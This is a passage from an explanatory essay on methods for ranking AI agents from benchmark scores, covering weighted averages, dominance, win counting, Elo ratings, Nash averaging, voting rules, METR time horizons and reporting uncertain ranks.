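Hernández-Orallo distinguishes three ways to combine an agent's expected scores $V_\mu$ over a set of tasks $M$: the weighted average, the worst case and the best case.

$$\sum_{\mu \in M} w_\mu V_\mu, \qquad \min_{\mu \in M} V_\mu, \qquad \max_{\mu \in M} V_\mu$$

D scores higher in the worst case, 0.6 to 0.3, and C scores higher in the best case, 0.9 to 0.7. Neither comparison uses weights. Comparing worst cases suits an evaluator who can't predict which task will arrive and needs a guaranteed minimum on all of them, while comparing best cases suits one who will use the agent only for the task it does best.

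Without weights, a single task can determine every agent's worst or best case. One impossible task makes every agent's worst case 0, and one trivial task makes every agent's best case 1. Benchmarks often contain broken tasks that no agent can pass, so the worst case over a whole benchmark would rarely be informative.

### When no weights are needed

If one agent's expected score is at least as high as another's on every task and higher on at least one, the first agent has the higher average under any set of positive weights. This is called dominance. It leaves many pairs of agents unranked because each agent is better than the other on some task. For these pairs, some weights favour one agent and other weights favour the other.

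When no agent dominates, partial knowledge of the weights can be enough to choose one. A company that knows only that at least 70% of its tasks are bug fixes can choose C, because C ranks first whenever bug fixes make up more than 60% of tasks.

One agent's score distribution can also dominate another's. If $P(S_1 \ge t) \ge P(S_2 \ge t)$ at every pass mark $t$, the second agent cannot have a higher expected score than the first under any increasing scoring rule.

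Comparing agents by the distributions of their scores pooled over a whole benchmark still requires task weights. Suppose one agent always scores 1 on the first of two tasks and 0 on the second, while another always scores 0 on the first and 0.9 on the second. With equal weights, the first agent's pooled scores reach every level at least as often as the second's, and levels above 0.9 more often. But if the second task should carry 80% of the weight, the second agent has the higher expected score, 0.72 to 0.20.

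Noise makes dominance hard to establish on real benchmarks. After training, the model that Milletarì and Kundu tested had a lower observed pass rate on 16 retail tasks than before, but chance could explain those drops. Showing that the trained model is at least as good on every task would require many trials of each.

### Counting wins

Another way to compare agents is to ask which one does better more often. Three agents each have three equally likely scores.

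| Agent | Possible scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| F | 0.2, 0.4, 0.9 | 0.5 |
| G | 0.1, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.5 |
| H | 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 | 0.5 |

If F and G each make one independent attempt, there are nine equally likely pairs of scores. F wins one pair when it scores 0.2, one when it scores 0.4 and all three when it scores 0.9, so it beats G with probability 5/9. G likewise beats H, and H beats F, each with probability 5/9. No ranking of the three agents fits these results, and an evaluator who always switched to the likely winner would keep cycling through them. Ranking agents by average score can't produce such a cycle, because numbers have an order.

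Counting wins also ignores margins. Suppose one agent always scores 0.5, and another scores 0.6 in 60% of its trials and 0 in the rest. The second agent wins 60% of comparisons, but its expected score is only 0.36. This is a reason to prefer averages when the size of the difference between scores is meaningful. When a judge can rank two results but not measure how much better one is, only wins can be counted.

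### Elo ratings

The Elo system, which Arpad Elo designed for chess, turns wins and losses into one number per player. If agents $i$ and $j$ have ratings $r_i$ and $r_j$, the predicted probability that $i$ wins is

$$\hat{p}_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(r_i - r_j)/400}}.$$

A player rated 100 points above an opponent has a predicted 64% chance of winning. After each match, a player's rating changes by $\eta(S - \hat{p})$, where $S$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, $\hat{p}$ is the player's predicted chance of winning, and $\eta$ is usually 16 or 32. With $\eta = 32$, a player who beats an opponent rated 100 points higher gains $32 \times 0.64 \approx 20$ points.

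Elo doesn't need a common scoring scale, and it can give agents comparable ratings even if some of them never face each other. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) notes that *Chatbot Arena*, a site that ranks language models by asking users to choose between two answers, has used Elo. The paper also points out that Elo ignores which task produced a result. Users of such a site therefore unknowingly set the task weights through the questions they type.

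The Elo formula assumes that if one player usually beats a second, and the second usually beats a third, the first will usually beat the third. Balduzzi and colleagues tested this on programs that play Go. A version of AlphaGo with a value network beat a version with a policy network 70% of the time. The policy version beat Zen every time, and Zen beat the value version 60% of the time. Elo predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. An extended version gives each agent two more numbers, $x$ and $y$, and adds $x_i y_j - y_i x_j$ to the difference in ratings. It predicted the right favourite in all three, but its predictions no longer correspond to a single ranking.

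An agent's Elo rating also depends on which other agents are playing. Balduzzi and colleagues give a rock-paper-scissors example with three agents that each beat the next in a cycle 99% of the time, so all three win half their matches. Adding an identical copy of one agent raises the average win rate of the agent that beats it to 66% and lowers the average win rate of the agent it beats to 34%. A company that submits several near-identical models to a leaderboard can change its rivals' ratings in this way, even unintentionally.

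### Weights from a game

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging to keep copies from changing the ratings. In the version for benchmarks, one player chooses a mixture of agents to get the highest expected score, and an opponent chooses a mixture of tasks to make that score as low as possible. At an equilibrium, neither can do better by changing its own mixture. The opponent's equilibrium mixture gives the task weights, and each agent's rating is its average score under those weights. If several equilibria exist, the method uses the one that spreads the weight most evenly. Duplicating a task doesn't change the ratings because the copies share the original's weight.

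Balduzzi and colleagues applied the idea to 20 agents, including a human player, on 54 Atari games. The human tied for first place. They conclude that programs' average scores at the time appeared superhuman because the collection of games was skewed towards those that suited the programs.

For agents C and D, the opponent would put all its weight on migrations, where even the better agent, D, scores only 0.6 and C scores 0.3. A company with nine bugs for every migration would learn nothing from these scores about most of its work. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects more generally that the method may judge agents on a few tasks and ignore the rest of the data, and that it leaves no way to say that some tasks matter more. Balduzzi and colleagues themselves warn that the method takes control away from the user.

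A small change in one success rate can also make the weights jump. If D's success rate on bugs were 0.61, the opponent would still put all the weight on migrations, and C would be rated 0.30 to D's 0.60. If it were 0.59, the opponent would put 49% of the weight on bugs, and the two agents would tie at about 0.595. Two percentage points is well within the noise of a typical single run. A pass-or-fail task that every agent fails would take all the weight and give every agent a rating of 0, so an evaluator would have to remove such tasks first.

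### Tasks as voters

Voting methods treat each task as a voter that ranks the agents. With the 57 Atari games, for example, each game's vote is the list of agents in order of average score. The scores don't need to be put on a common scale, and a game that awards thousands of points counts no more than one that awards ten. Evaluators can also give important tasks extra votes.

Voting has the drawback of counting small and large margins the same. If one agent scores 0.51, 0.51 and 0.10 on three tasks, and another scores 0.50, 0.50 and 0.90, the first wins two votes to one, although its average is 0.37 and the second agent's is 0.63. Further trials could easily reverse its two narrow wins. Voting therefore doesn't reduce the need for repeated trials, because each vote is only as reliable as the average scores it compares.

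Results also depend on the voting rule. The Borda count gives an agent one point for every agent it beats on each task. If J beats K on three tasks out of five, J wins by 3 points to 2. If a weak agent L is added, and it comes last on those three tasks but second on the other two, behind K and ahead of J, K wins by 7 points to 6. Rules based on majorities between pairs avoid this reversal when one agent beats every other, but they can produce cycles like that of F, G and H. A rule called maximal lotteries handles a cycle by giving each agent a probability instead of naming a winner. It chooses the probabilities so that no other agent or mixture of agents would beat the resulting mixture on average. In a symmetrical cycle of three, each agent gets one third, which reflects the tie but gives a buyer little help in choosing.

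Weighted averages seem better for most agent benchmarks, since the scores have a meaning and the evaluator can state the weights. Voting is more attractive for combining benchmarks whose scales are not comparable.

### Time horizons

METR summarises an agent's results by the length of task it can handle. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the time people typically take to complete tasks that an agent completes with a 50% success rate. The agent's own running time doesn't count.

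To estimate it, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Where this isn't possible, it uses an expert's estimate or the time from a quality check. Each agent then makes six attempts at every task, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A logistic curve relates the probability of success $p$ to the human time $t$:

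$$\ln\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t.$$

The number $\alpha$ reflects the agent's ability, and $\beta$ is how much its log-odds of success fall each time the task length doubles. Setting $p = 0.5$ makes the left side 0, so the 50% horizon is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$. Setting $p = 0.8$ makes it $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$, so the 80% horizon is shorter by a factor of $2^{1.39/\beta}$.

Because this factor depends on $\beta$, agents can rank differently on the two horizons. For example, one agent might have a 50% horizon of 4 hours and $\beta = 0.5$, and another a 50% horizon of 3 hours and $\beta = 0.8$.

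| | Gradual decline | Steep decline |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 4 hours | 3 hours |
| 80% horizon | 35 minutes | 54 minutes |
| Success on 30-minute tasks | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Success on 2-hour tasks | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Success on 8-hour tasks | 0.38 | 0.24 |

The agent with the steep decline is better at short tasks and worse at long ones, so choosing between the 50% and 80% horizons partly means choosing which task lengths matter more. A company that knows its own mix of task lengths can instead compute each agent's expected score from the whole curve. If 80% of its tasks take half an hour and 20% take 8 hours, the agent with the steep decline has the higher expected score, 0.76 to 0.73, despite its shorter 50% horizon.

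In METR figures collected in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), Grok 4 had a longer 50% horizon than o3, at 1 hour 50 minutes versus 1 hour 32 minutes. Its 80% horizon was apparently shorter than o3's, because o3 and Claude 4 Opus shared the lead at 20 minutes.

Noise in the slopes may partly explain such reversals. Nguyen and Fithian show that a version of METR's model in which all agents share one slope predicts held-out results better than the original on 11 of 12 measures. With a shared slope, every agent's 80% horizon is the same fraction of its 50% horizon, so the agents rank in the same order at every success level.

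An agent's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of similar length, so a horizon doesn't describe its chance on each one. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

Equal ratios between horizons also don't mean equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI systems, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This affects how large a lead looks but not which agent is ahead, as long as longer tasks are never easier on average.

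*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that the longest horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. The original tasks are now too short to measure the newest agents well. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours in early 2026, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is this wide because few tasks were long enough to make the agent fail. In May 2026, METR warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable on its current tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

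Errors in the human times affect these absolute figures more than the order of agents. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3. But all agents attempt the same tasks, so such an error should lengthen or shorten their horizons together.

Using a different set of tasks could have a larger effect. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons on real work inside OpenAI and Google with METR-style horizons for comparable models. The METR-style horizons were 33 and 41 times as long. They were estimates converted from another index, so the conversion may account for some of the gap. The comparison is still a strong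 reason not to treat a benchmark horizon as the length of job an agent can do in an office.

### Reporting uncertain ranks

All of these methods rank agents from estimates, and a list numbered from 1 to 4 doesn't show how uncertain those estimates are. Suppose four agents have estimated scores with independent standard errors of 0.02, so the difference between any two has a standard error of 0.028. To keep the overall chance of a false lead among the six pairs below 5%, a difference must be at least 0.075 to count as a lead.

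| Agent | Estimated score | Range of ranks | Probability of being the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.72 | 1 to 2 | 0.92 |
| Q | 0.68 | 1 to 3 | 0.08 |
| R | 0.64 | 2 to 3 | below 0.01 |
| T | 0.55 | 4 | below 0.01 |

An agent's best possible rank is one more than the number of agents clearly ahead of it. Its worst possible rank is the total number of agents minus the number clearly behind it. Only P is clearly ahead of R and only T is clearly behind it, so R is second or third.

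Many leaderboards mark ties instead, which causes a problem here because P ties with Q and Q ties with R, but P is clearly better than R. Any division into separate tiers has to split a tied pair or group two agents that differ. Giving each agent a range of ranks avoids this problem.

The last column treats all true scores as equally plausible before the test. It is more useful to someone who has to choose an agent now, because P is the best bet even though its lead over Q isn't significant. It should appear beside the size of the lead, because enough trials can make it almost certain that one agent is better even when the difference is trivial. Elo ratings and time horizons have no simple formula for these probabilities, so an evaluator can resample the tasks and trials many times, recompute the ranking each time and count how often each agent comes first.

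The probability that one agent is better on average differs from the probability that it wins a single comparison. B beats A in 65% of trials however much data the evaluator collects, but the probability that B has the higher expected score starts near one half and approaches 1 as trials accumulate.

None of these figures accounts for uncertainty about the weights. For C and D, it is clearest to report that D is better if bug fixes have less than 60% of the weight and C is better if they have more. Treating every value of $w$ as equally likely would give D a 60% chance of being the better agent, but that assumption is itself a choice about the weights, and a company that mostly fixes bugs has no reason to accept it.
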